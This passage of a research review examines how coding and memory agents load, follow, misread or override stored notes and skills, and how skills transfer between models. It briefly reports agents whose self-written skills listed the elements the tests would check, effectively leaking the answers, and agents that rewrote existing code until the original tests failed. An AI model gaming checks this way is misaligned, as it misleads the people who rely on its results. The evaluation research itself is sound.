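One remedy is to select tasks instead of runs. Experimenters first run each task several times with the skills available and record the tasks on which the agent usually retrieves one. They then compare both arms on those tasks using new runs, and count every run, including those in which the agent doesn't search. In the example with good and bad starts, both arms would pass 60% of the time, so the measured effect would correctly be zero.

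Another method is to divide the overall effect by the share of runs with retrieval, as medical researchers do when some patients in a trial don't take the drug. If the skills in the example raised the pass rate after a bad start from 30% to 40%, the overall effect would be +5 pp. Half the runs involve retrieval, so the effect per retrieval is 5 / 0.5 = 10 pp, which matches the rise from 30% to 40%. The same-task effect would be −20 pp.

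This division works only if the stored text has no effect on runs that don't retrieve it, and an experiment by Hua and colleagues shows how this assumption can fail. They rewrote the descriptions of four skills, left everything else in the skill folders unchanged, and ran 87 tasks three times with each version. The agent opened the skill in 62% of runs with the old descriptions and in every run with the new ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 97%. Dividing the 44 pp gain in accuracy by the 38 pp increase in opening gives an effect of 115 pp per extra opening, which is impossible because accuracy can't rise by more than 100 pp. Some of the improvement must have come from the new descriptions themselves, either because they contained useful rules or because they changed how the agent read the rest of the skill.

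The most reliable remedy is to let chance decide what the agent retrieves. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, published a method for this in October 2026. It addresses a related problem, which is that a note the search never returns will always look useless. Deleting it changes nothing, so a comparison with and without it gives zero even if the note contains exactly what the agent needs. In their notation, the utility of a memory m for a question q is:

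U(m | q) = P(m is retrieved | q) × U_R(m | q)

where U_R is the effect of the memory once it is in the context. If the first factor is zero, no number of runs with and without the stored memory can reveal the second. This was the case for 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversation histories, and 67% in another, LoCoMo.

The method reserves a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories and leaves the rest to the normal search. With 90 questions, two reserved places per question and 32 memories, each memory is drawn about five or six times. The experimenter then compares the answers given with and without each memory in the context, weighted by the memory's known chance of appearing. This raised the probability of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.66. The gain came from memories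 the normal search had missed, as the method made no difference for those it had already returned.

A score of 0.66 is still modest. Behnam and Wang found that a memory's measured utility on past questions didn't predict its value on new ones. Their experiments also inserted the text directly, which may affect an agent differently from opening a skill by choice.

For skills, an experimenter could randomize at the moment of opening. Whenever the agent opened a skill, the harness would return at random either the real text or an unrelated text of equal length. The comparison would then include only runs in which the agent had chosen to look, so good and bad starts would be equally common in both groups. Cho and Park's content controls come close to this, since an agent can't know what its first search will return. On the problems that both conditions shared, Gemini did 3.8 to 14.0 percentage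 points worse with the real skills than with filler, though only one of the three differences was statistically significant. DeepSeek did 0 to 4.1 points better with the real skills.

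## How often successors ignore, misread or override what they load

A log can confirm that an agent opened a note, but someone has to read the rest of the run record to find out what the agent did with it. Published rates for just one behavior, acting on outdated stored text, range from 0% to almost 100%. Part of that range comes from differences between tasks, and much of the rest comes from how experimenters label and count cases.

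### Five labels for a run record

A workable scheme gives each run-note pair one of five labels. The examples use this note: "If the API tests report 'connection refused', start Redis before you look for a bug."

| Label | What the record has to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never opened | No command that successfully read the note | The agent sees the file name and goes straight to the code |
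| Opened without effect | A successful read, then the same conduct as in runs without the note | It reads the note, gets the errors and still searches the code for a bug |
| Misread or misapplied | An action that comes from the note but departs from its wording, or a task that doesn't meet its condition | A different database refuses the connection, and the agent restarts Redis |
| Followed correctly | The action the note prescribes, in a situation it covers | It starts Redis after the first error |
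| Knowingly overridden | A sign that the agent registered the instruction, then an action against it | It remarks that the project no longer uses Redis and starts the new database |

Labels such as "followed correctly" also need a comparison with runs that don't load the note. If agents start Redis right after the first error in 70% of runs with the note and 20% of runs without it, 70% of the runs with the note would be labeled "followed correctly", but the note accounts for only about 50 percentage points.

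The scheme counts an override only if it leaves a trace, such as a remark in the agent's reasoning or a command that checks the note's claim. If an agent silently does the opposite of what a note recommends, the scheme labels the case "opened without effect", so its count of overrides is a minimum.

Labelers should code each statement separately, not the whole file, because an agent can follow one line and ignore the next. They should also record task success in a separate column. If the harness puts the text straight into the prompt, "never opened" can't occur, so a more useful first label is "never relevant", for runs in which the task doesn't involve what the note describes.

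### Checking the labels

Labelers who know which runs had the note are likely to see traces of it, so they shouldn't be told. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used a second model to judge whether an agent's final reply mentioned a conflict, without telling it which condition the run came from. The condition is harder to hide in a full run record, because the note's text appears there. One solution is to remove that text and mix in records of runs without the note. Any "followed correctly" label on those runs is a coincidence, and the rate of such labels shows how often the labeler sees use where there was none.

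*Demystifying Agent Skills* shows what can happen without this precaution. In 528 comparisons, a language model judged three runs of the same task side by side: one with no stored experience, one with edited records of earlier runs, and one with a skill distilled from those records. The prompt included the skill and named each run's condition. The judge labeled 55 of the 312 successful entries without stored experience "skill-guided success", although those agents had no skill. Each of these runs seems to have appeared in six comparisons, and 55 isn't a multiple of six, so the judge probably labeled the same run differently in different comparisons. The judge also credited the skill with all but two of the 327 successes by agents that had one. But 59.1% of runs succeeded without stored experience and 61.9% with a skill, so much of that credit is probably undeserved.

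A second annotator is the other standard check. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, used a model to judge how much each memory had influenced an answer, then had a person label 150 of the same cases without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed on 145 (96.7%). Most of the memories had no influence, so chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, and κ, which corrects for chance, is 0.87. They agreed on all 127 cases that the person labeled as no influence, but on only 18 of the other 23. In a second sample, chosen to include more of the rare cases, agreement fell to 74.0% and κ to 0.61. Reporting only the 96.7% would overstate how reliable the labels are when a memory does influence the answer.

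For *Demystifying Agent Skills*, a person sorted 238 provisional labels into the final 12 categories and matched the model's sorting 95.8% of the time (κ = 0.952). This agreement supports the categories, but the check didn't cover the 1,584 labels that the judge later gave to runs.

### The same runs as records and as skills

The same study has the most direct comparison so far of raw and condensed experience. The experimenters chose tasks that agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and picked five run records for each. They turned these into stored state in two ways. "Workflow memory" was a cleaned-up version of the records, which they appended to the task instructions. The skill was a SKILL.md file with steps, common failures and a final check, which a model distilled from the same five records and the agent had to open. Agents then attempted the same tasks again, five times in each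 condition. When all five records came from successful runs, the success rates were:

| Agent and benchmark | Neither | Workflow memory | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 44.5% | 75.5% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 62.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 55.2% | 74.3% |
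| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 53.1% | 66.9% |

In the first row, Codex succeeded in 117 of 155 runs with the skill, 69 with workflow memory and 92 with neither. The same past runs therefore raised success when loaded as a skill and lowered it when loaded as workflow memory. Workflow memory still raised success in four of the six rows, while the skill raised it in all six. Timeouts may be part of the reason. The judge labelled 10.6% of runs with workflow memory as timeouts, compared with 4.4% with a skill and 1.7% with neither, and long records contain dead ends that can distract an agent.

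In one task, the agent had to speed up an online shop's checkout without bypassing the outside services it depends on. With no stored experience, the agent cut checkout to 7 milliseconds but failed the test that checks for those services. With workflow memory, it sent two requests together but waited for both before sending a third, and took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. The skill advised sending each request as soon as its data arrived. The agent with the skill followed this advice correctly and averaged 712 milliseconds.

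Skills did worse when the past runs had gone badly. When the skill was written from five failed runs, agents scored lower with it than with no stored experience in all six rows. Over all mixtures of successful and failed runs, agents with the skill scored 6.1 pp higher than those with workflow memory (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4), but only 2.8 pp higher than those with no stored experience (−2.3 to +8.0). The agents were also repeating tasks the skills came from, much as in Reflexion, although the skill writer was told to leave out task-specific paths and data.

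The judge chose "guidance misapplied or ignored" for 53 of the 528 runs with a skill (10.0%). This category merges two of the five labels above, one for skills that changed nothing and one for skills that changed something for the worse. The judge put each run in only one category, and put nearly every success in "skill-guided success". The 10.0% is therefore the share of runs that the judge thought failed for this reason. It leaves out agents that ignored their skill and succeeded anyway, and there could be many of them.

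### How this fits with agents that neglect their lessons

These gains seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that altering condensed lessons rarely changes success, but those lessons were often a vague sentence or two, while each skill here was a procedure for the task at hand. Skills from the same source can also vary a lot. In one test, the experimenters didn't tell the skill writer which of the past runs had succeeded. With Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2, success fell from 79.2% to 42.3%, even though all five runs had succeeded and the writer lacked only that fact. Codex's score barely changed (75.5% and 76.8%).

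These results come from GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in commercial coding harnesses. Zhao and colleagues tested a largely different set of 13 models, many of them small, in research frameworks.

The outcome measures differ too. Zhao and colleagues altered a text and counted the lost successes, while *Demystifying Agent Skills* compares two intact texts. The studies may not disagree about raw experience, because workflow memory that lowers Codex's success rate by 15 pp still has a large effect on behavior.

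The direct test would be to apply Zhao and colleagues' alterations to these skills, but nobody has done so yet. The closest evidence comes from two short texts that the experimenters substituted for the skill when testing Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2. Gemini's success rate was 47.7% with a three-to-five-step plan based on the task instructions, 59.2% with a template that stressed testing, 50.0% with nothing added, and 79.2% with the skill. Evidently, not just any short procedure matches the skill, though the substitutes were placed in the prompt rather than in a skill file.

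### What agents open as the library grows

In a separate experiment, agents worked on SkillsBench tasks with the right skill and 4 to 99 others available. For each run, the experimenters measured "precision", the share of the skills the agent opened or called that were right. A run in which it opened or called none scored zero. Average precision across Codex and Gemini CLI fell from 29.6% with 5 skills in the library to 3.3% with 100.

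Much of this drop in precision comes from the larger library rather than worse judgment. If only one skill is right, an agent that opens every skill has a precision of 20% in a library of 5 and 1% in a library of 100. With 100 skills, Gemini's precision was 0.7%, and it opened the right skill in about two-thirds of runs. It would get these results if it opened the whole library in two-thirds of its runs, perhaps with a single command that printed every file, and opened nothing in the others. Codex was more selective, with a precision of 5.9%.

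Success rose only slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. The experimenters infer that opening the exact skill is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for success. But they report no runs without skills in this experiment, so the skills may have made no difference at any library size. When the same agents only had to name the useful skills, without doing the task, their precision was 70.0% with 5 skills and 63.7% with 100. They can pick out the right skill far better than the files they opened suggest, and in a large library, opening a file is weak evidence that an agent used it.

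### Too much influence and too little

Cao and colleagues measured misuse in single answers to questions about health, coding and general matters. Each question comes with several blocks of memory about the user, which they split into separate statements. Every statement has a target level of influence:

- **Ignore:** it should leave no trace in the answer.
- **Bound:** it should give limited support.
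- **Control:** it should determine a main conclusion, constraint or recommendation.

In one example, a user asks which medical tests doctors recommend for a couple who can't conceive. The memory that the couple has been trying for three years is labeled Control because it should lead the model to recommend evaluating both partners. The user's age, 21, is labeled Bound, and the paper calendar on which she tracks her cycle is labeled Ignore.

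With the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, an answer's over-use and under-use are:

O = sum of max(actual level − target level, 0)

U = sum of max(target level − actual level, 0)

An answer that makes passing use of the calendar but takes no account of the three years has O = 1 and U = 2. In the terms of the coding scheme, over-use is a form of misapplying a note, and a statement with no influence where it should have some is "opened without effect". The table gives the share of answers with at least one error of each kind, and the share with none:

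| Model | Any over-use | Any under-use | No error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.3% | 35.8% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 37.9% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.7% | 31.6% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.3% | 37.7% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.5% | 35.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.1% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.3% | 32.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 61.6% | 15.3% |
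| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.2% | 31.1% | 12.2% |

Cao and colleagues find that every model except Qwen3-8B over-uses memory in more answers than it under-uses it, but their benchmark offers many more chances for over-use. They added irrelevant statements on purpose, and 84.3% of all statements belong in the Ignore class. An average example has about 14.4 statements that a model could over-use and 2.4 that it could under-use. If errors were independent and equally likely for each statement, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would mean that it over-uses about 5% of the statements it could over-use and under-uses about 17% of those it could under-use. By this rough calculation, all nine models are more likely to neglect a relevant statement than to misuse an irrelevant one.

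### Planting a contradiction

An experimenter can measure override by planting a note that the environment shows to be false. For example, the note might list tests/api as the tests' location after they have moved to tests/server. The agent's response counts as obeying if it acts on the note, checking if it looks at the environment first, and rejecting if it then acts on what it found there. Other runs should have a corrected note or no note, because an agent might guess the old location without reading it in a note.

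*When Memory Lies* (2026) describes a clean test in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. At every step, the prompt contains an accurate, current picture of the grid and 64 stored notes, some of which mark a square as safe when it now has a hole. The notes never hide any of the picture, so if removing the false ones reduces deaths, the agent must have relied on them over the picture.

Xu and Wu tested whether coding agents follow an instruction file when the existing code contradicts it. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specifies one convention (such as printing messages) and all the existing code uses another (such as logging them). Each convention is in the instruction file in some projects and in the existing code in others, so a model's default preference for one convention can't explain the results. Claude Code, with Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, with GPT-6 Sol,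 added a feature to each project. A script classified all 720 choices in the new code, of which 90.1% matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the existing code.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Labelers therefore need to record whether an agent noticed a contradiction separately from what it did about it.

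The agents weren't clearly wrong to obey the file, though. "Use print()" is a rule as well as a description, and the agents weren't told whether the file or the code was out of date. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence, 91.4% of choices followed the code. They think agents normally follow the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary how the file reached the model. If the explanation is right, a successor would give less weight to the same line in a notes file that it opens with a tool, which would be easy to test.

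### Outdated lines in real projects

A note can also be plainly false, as when it names a folder that no longer exists. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such lines from active projects and ran agents on 22 bug fixes with each line left stale, corrected or removed. They did 732 runs in total, using two Claude models in Claude Code. Their main measure was whether the agent ran, read or wrote the obsolete path, a fixed rule that leaves little to a labeler's judgment.

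| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is a case of "never relevant", since none of the bugs required the file that the line names. In the middle row, agents guessed the outdated folder from the structure of the code in 20 of the 80 runs without the line, so some of the 55 would probably have gone there anyway. The wording of the task also made a large difference. Agents used the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when it named the broken function.

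In 130 of the 133 runs where agents followed the instruction file to an obsolete path, they later reached the right place, typically within two tool calls. It is better to code the first and final actions separately, because a single label per run would hide this change. Agents' own words are a poor guide to whether the file influenced them, since they cited it before using the path in only 2 of the 133 runs. In 21 runs, they told the user about the problem at the end. No agent corrected the file, so the next one would load the same line.

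None of this showed in the success rate. For the test command, agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs whether the line was stale, correct or missing. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests, and the harness didn't flag an error. Sonnet also needed about two more tool calls with the stale command than with the corrected one (7.8 against 5.8), though Mehtiyev and colleagues call that result exploratory.

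### Notes that an agent could have checked

In those projects, the agent learned the path was dead as soon as it tried to use it. But often an outdated note produces no error, and the agent finds out only if it checks. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six one-line memories from a business and let them look up the source records of two before making a decision. According to one memory, a discount had lost the company customers and was not to be used again. A later record in the archive withdrew the ban.

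The models looked up that memory in 20.1% of runs, and in 23.1% of a replication. Picking two of the six at random would have included it a third of the time. When the memory didn't contain the prohibition, they looked it up in 66.9% and 72.9% of runs, so the models apparently check less when a note seems settled. When the record had been withdrawn, 77.3% of decisions followed the outdated memory. The figure was 74.7% in both the replication and a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

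Once models saw the newer record, they nearly always acted on it. Models that looked it up themselves acted on it in 32 of 32 runs, and when Nakayashiki forced one of the two lookups to be the relevant one, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record. In a further experiment, models selected the critical memory in 17.0% of runs with two lookups and 88.7% with four. Each run is only a choice among five listed actions, which is much simpler than an agent's usual work. Still, the main failure here is failing to look up the newer record, whereas in Xu and Wu's Python projects, Claude Code knew of the conflict and mostly obeyed the file anyway. The most likely reason is that Nakayashiki's archive explicitly marks the old record as replaced, while nothing in the Python projects marked the file that way.

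Many real conflicts are even less explicit. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which later information makes an old memory wrong without directly contradicting it, such as when someone who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. They separately tested whether a model notices the change, rejects a question that assumes the old state, and acts on the new state unprompted. They report that models often accept outdated assumptions in a user's question.

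### Why these rates can't be pooled

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things:

| Study | Rate | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and Wu | 90.1% followed the outdated file | Coding choices, four or five per run |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | 0%, 69% and 98% used the obsolete path | Runs, one figure for each outdated line |
| Nakayashiki | 75–77% followed the outdated memory | Decisions with two lookups allowed |
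| Cao and colleagues | 50–80% over-used a memory | Answers with at least one error among about 16 statements |
| *Demystifying Agent Skills* | 10.0% misapplied or ignored the skill | Runs, almost all of them failures |

Two studies that use the same unit may still measure different abilities. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a method that rejected 99.0% of harmful memories on 87 examples. The method compares a model's answers with no memory, with one memory and with an altered copy of that memory, and keeps the memory only if it helps. But it also filtered memories using the benchmark's own labels of which were harmful, so the 99.0% can't show how well it would detect harmful memories without those labels.

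Most of these experimenters also built their tasks to provoke a conflict, so their rates don't show how often agents meet one in ordinary work. Adding up the runs for Mehtiyev and colleagues' three lines gives 133 of 244, or 55%. That figure doesn't describe any one of the lines, and it would have been lower if they had run more tasks on the line that no agent needed.

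## Giving one agent's notes to another

A successor may run on a newer or cheaper model than the agent that wrote its notes. To find out whether the notes still work, an experimenter can have several models write notes and several models load them. The results form a grid, with writers in rows and readers in columns. Each reader also needs runs without notes, because a strong model may score well whatever it loads. Each cell then holds a gain:

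gain(w, r) = P(reader r with notes by w) − P(reader r with no notes)

In this invented example, reader A scores 40% and reader B scores 60% without notes:

| | Reader A | Reader B | Writer's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes by A | +10 pp | +4 pp | +7 pp |
| Notes by B | +6 pp | +12 pp | +9 pp |
| Reader's average | +8 pp | +8 pp | +8 pp |

The row averages show that B writes slightly more useful notes, and the column averages show that both readers gain equally from notes. What remains in a cell after accounting for both averages is the pairing effect:

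pairing effect = gain − writer's average − reader's average + overall average

For A reading its own notes, this is 10 − 7 − 8 + 8 = +3 pp. B also gains 3 pp more from its own notes than the averages predict, and each model gains 3 pp less from the other's notes, so here notes work best for the model that wrote them.

An estimate of a pairing effect combines the noise of several cells, so it takes more runs than an estimate of an average. Each writer should also produce several libraries, since any one of them may be unusually good or bad. The test of Voyager's library in AutoGPT used one library and 12 trials, too few to separate these effects.

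### The same model in a fresh session

The condition closest to inheritance is one where the same model writes and reads the notes. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their SkillsBench combinations. In one session, they gave an agent the task's instructions and files, along with Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but removed the curated skills. They told the agent to write skills for this type of task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

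| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | −8.1 pp |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | −11.3 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | −11.5 pp |

The margin of error on each change is about 8 percentage points if the runs are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for all three.

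To find the cause, Li and colleagues read a small number of run records, chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions. In 10 of the 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skill files.

Where agents did use the files, they could inherit a mistake. In a task about a scanned 3D object, the writer claimed that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters and supplied a script to convert them. Two later runs used the script without question and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, with every other step correct. The curated skill warns against this very assumption. (Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the failure was partly a matter of how the task was graded.)

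The clearest success for self-written skills was misleading. Claude Code fixed a visually unstable web page with a skill it had written itself and failed with the curated one. But the agent that wrote the skill had been working inside the graded workspace, and the skill named the faulty components and every page element that the tests would check, so the agent that used it had in effect been given the answers.

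In Claude Code, the writing session could also prevent the task from being completed, because it shared a single trial with the solving session. On one task, the writer produced and checked a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The trial ended before the solving session had delivered anything.

These findings explain why the skills didn't help, but they don't fully explain why Codex and Gemini did worse than with no skills. Those agents had a full session for the task, and a file that an agent never finds shouldn't lower its score. If 10 in 12 is typical, only a sixth of Codex's runs used the skills. Even if all of those runs had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by about 8 pp (a sixth of 46.8), but it fell by 11.3 pp. Gemini's pass rate would have fallen by at most 6 pp. A few missing runs may account for up to 1 pp of Codex's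 drop and 3 pp of Gemini's. The way Li and colleagues chose the records they examined may also have made them unrepresentative, or something besides the skills may have differed between the arms.

A more basic limitation of the experiment as a test of inheritance is that the writer wasn't allowed to do the task, so it had little experience to pass on. Its skills mostly contained the model's existing assumptions, including its wrong guesses.

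### Skills refined until they pass

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, got a very different result on 85 SkillsBench tasks by letting the writer do the task and test its work:

1. The writer reads the task and some background documents, writes a skill, and uses the skill to do the task.
2. A separate session of the same model, which sees the output but not the skill, writes tests and reports what failed. The writer revises the skill until the output passes.
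3. The benchmark's hidden tests grade a fresh run with the skill. The writer learns only whether that run passed.
4. If it failed, the separate session writes harder tests and the cycle repeats, for at most five rounds of hidden tests.

With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the pass rates were:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| The task alone | 30.6% |
| Skills it wrote in one pass before starting | 32.0% |
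| Skills that an earlier session wrote and tested by itself | 34.1% |
| Background documents | 42.4% |
| Skills written from the documents and revised using only pass or fail | 41.1% |
| Curated skills | 53.5% |
| Skills from the full procedure | 71.1% |

The 34.1% row is the closest to Li and colleagues' experiment, and it shows no loss. In this condition, the writer could try out its skills, and the reader learned from the task instructions that skills were available. Those two differences may be enough to avoid harm, but the gain was only 3.5 percentage points.

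The background documents alone can account for 11.8 pp of the full procedure's 40.5 pp gain. Revising skills based on pass or fail results added nothing more, although Zhang and colleagues ran these two conditions only once each. The remaining 29 pp or so appeared when the writer also got detailed reports of what had failed, along with up to 15 extra repair attempts. Better feedback and more computation therefore both contributed, in unknown proportions.

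Zhang and colleagues refined each skill on one task and then evaluated it on that same task, so the difference in procedure doesn't show that refined skills help with new tasks. By the end of the refinement, the skills had passed the hidden tests at least once on 75 of the 85 tasks, so the agent reading a skill usually loaded a procedure that had already passed those same tests. Refining and evaluating on the same task also makes the comparison with curated skills unfair, since SkillsBench requires curated skills to serve a whole class of problems.

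The experiment is better evidence that a working procedure can move between models. Zhang and colleagues gave the skills developed with Opus 4.6 to six other models, in three harnesses:

| Reader | No skills | Opus's skills | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% | +35.4 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% | +43.1 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% | +44.1 pp |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% | +42.4 pp |
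| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% | +35.8 pp |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% | +38.2 pp |

Code may be part of the reason for such uniform gains, since a weaker model can call a tested function even if it couldn't have written one. In one task, the agent must find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. The agent writing the skill tried three versions before switching to a more precise search method. Its final skill had 64 lines of instructions and 142 lines of tested Python, while the five curated skills had 1,096 lines of documentation and no code.

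GPT-5.2 also developed its own skills by this procedure and scored 69.8% with them, 4.8 percentage points more than with Opus's. GPT-5.2 may work better with skills it wrote itself, but with only one such comparison, the gap could equally mean that it writes better skills than Opus.

### Five writers and six readers

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested a complete grid of writers and readers in each of five domains. Each reader first attempted half of a domain's tasks. A writer then distilled the records of those runs into one skill, which the reader had in its prompt for the other half. The experience therefore always came from the reader's own runs, and only the writer changed.

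Skills raised the score by 2.3 pp on average, but 25% of the 150 pairings had a negative result. In the table, a writer's average is taken over all readers and a reader's average over all writers:

| Domain | Negative pairings | Writers' averages | Readers' averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 47% | −0.7 to +1.6 pp | −1.7 to +4.9 pp |
| Web search (SEAL-0) | 33% | −0.1 to +4.9 pp | −1.0 to +5.3 pp |
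| Tool calling (BFCL-v4) | 17% | +1.8 to +4.3 pp | +1.1 to +5.2 pp |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 13% | +1.7 to +5.9 pp | +1.5 to +9.7 pp |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 13% | +0.9 to +3.1 pp | +0.4 to +2.9 pp |

Huang and colleagues describe this as a substantial risk of negative transfer, but the ALFWorld figure is weak evidence that skills do harm and may only show that these skills had very little effect. On ALFWorld, 47% of the pairings came out negative, and about half would do so by chance if skills had no effect. The largest drop there was 3.5 pp. The published scores are consistent with 134 tasks run three times each, which gives a margin of error of up to 7 pp if the runs are independent.

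Readers' averages vary more than writers' averages in all five domains, which suggests that which agent loads a skill matters more than which agent wrote it. Some of the extra variation is an artifact, because all five gains for a reader use the same baseline score, and a baseline that is high or low by chance shifts them together. Each reader also supplied its own experience, so its average reflects what it did in the earlier runs as well as how well it used the skill.

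The grid shows no advantage for a model that condenses its own experience. The five models that both wrote and read notes gained an average of 2.4 percentage points from their own notes and 2.6 from another model's.

Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which every reader got the same text. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's runs and another from the runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six models at these tasks. The skill based on GPT-5.4's runs helped all six readers, by 1.8 to 9.5 pp. The one based on Qwen's runs lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 pp and gave other readers modest gains at most. The source of the runs therefore seems to matter, but the test used only one skill from each source, so it is unclear how much of the difference was luck.

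### Skills that help another model more than their writer

A model that discovers a good procedure may not be able to carry it out. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example. In its method, an agent attempts training tasks, and a model summarizes the failures and successes in a persistent wiki. A model then uses the wiki to propose a change to one skill, and the harness keeps the change only if the agent's score on validation tasks rises. After eight rounds, the experimenters test the skills on tasks not used to develop them. They repeat the whole process three times and average the results.

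They then gave each set of skills to other models. These are the gains over no skills, in percentage points, for spreadsheet tasks and for OfficeQA, which asks questions about long documents:

| Tasks and writer | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen 4B | +6.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −11.2 | −32.4 |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen 27B | +18.4 | +26.2 | +40.9 | +23.7 | +12.9 |
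| Spreadsheets, Gemini | +8.4 | +24.5 | +35.2 | +20.5 | +26.1 |
| OfficeQA, Qwen 4B | −1.7 | +4.4 | +10.8 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| OfficeQA, Qwen 27B | −4.8 | +4.0 | +11.6 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| OfficeQA, Gemini | +2.0 | +4.6 | +10.4 | +0.1 | +12.1 |

On OfficeQA, Qwen 4B's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen 27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues say the smaller model gets distracted by long documents and goes back to its usual way of reading, while the larger one follows the search steps.

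The drop of 1.7 points may be noise. The larger model, Qwen 27B, gained 10 to 12 points regardless of who wrote the skills, so its gain may have little to do with these particular skills. The experiment had no filler-text control, so the gain could even be a presence effect. Gemini gained only from its own OfficeQA skills, which looks like a pairing effect.

Qwen 4B's spreadsheet skills did the most harm, cutting Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. According to Tang and colleagues, these skills contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. The workarounds kept Gemini from writing complete scripts, and small diagnostic checks used up its limited steps. The experimenters put the skills directly in the prompt, and an agent that could leave them unopened might have lost fewer points.

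Only 8 of Tang and colleagues' 80 pairings, which include those where a model read its own skills, scored below the reader's baseline, a much smaller share than in Huang and colleagues' grid. The two studies differ most for Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld. Its score without skills was similar in both (36.1% and 34.7%), but it lost 1.7 points on average with Huang and colleagues' skills and gained 28.7 with skills it had developed by the WikiSkill method.

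Repeated testing is a plausible reason, because Huang and colleagues wrote each skill once and didn't check whether it helped. But it can't be the only reason, because Tang and colleagues also tried Trace2Skill, the method that Huang and colleagues had simplified for their study, and it raised the same model's score by 14.1 points. The two studies' setups must differ in other ways that affect the scores.

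### What predicts a useful transfer

How well a model performs a task is a poor guide to how useful its skill files are. In Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills, but the skills it wrote were the least useful, with an average gain of 1.7 percentage points. Skills written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model at these tasks, were the most useful, with an average gain of 5.9 points. Tang and colleagues found that math skills written by Qwen 4B raised Gemma's score by 39.2 points, almost as much as those written by Qwen 27B (39.8).

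Models also don't reliably do better with their own skills than with another model's. In 54 comparisons drawn from Tang and colleagues' results, the model's own skills did better in 28 and another model's in 23, with three ties. The kind of task made more difference. Another model's skills did better in 10 of 12 comparisons in mathematics but only one of 12 in web search. Mathematical procedures may be more general, while search skills may depend more on how a particular model searches.

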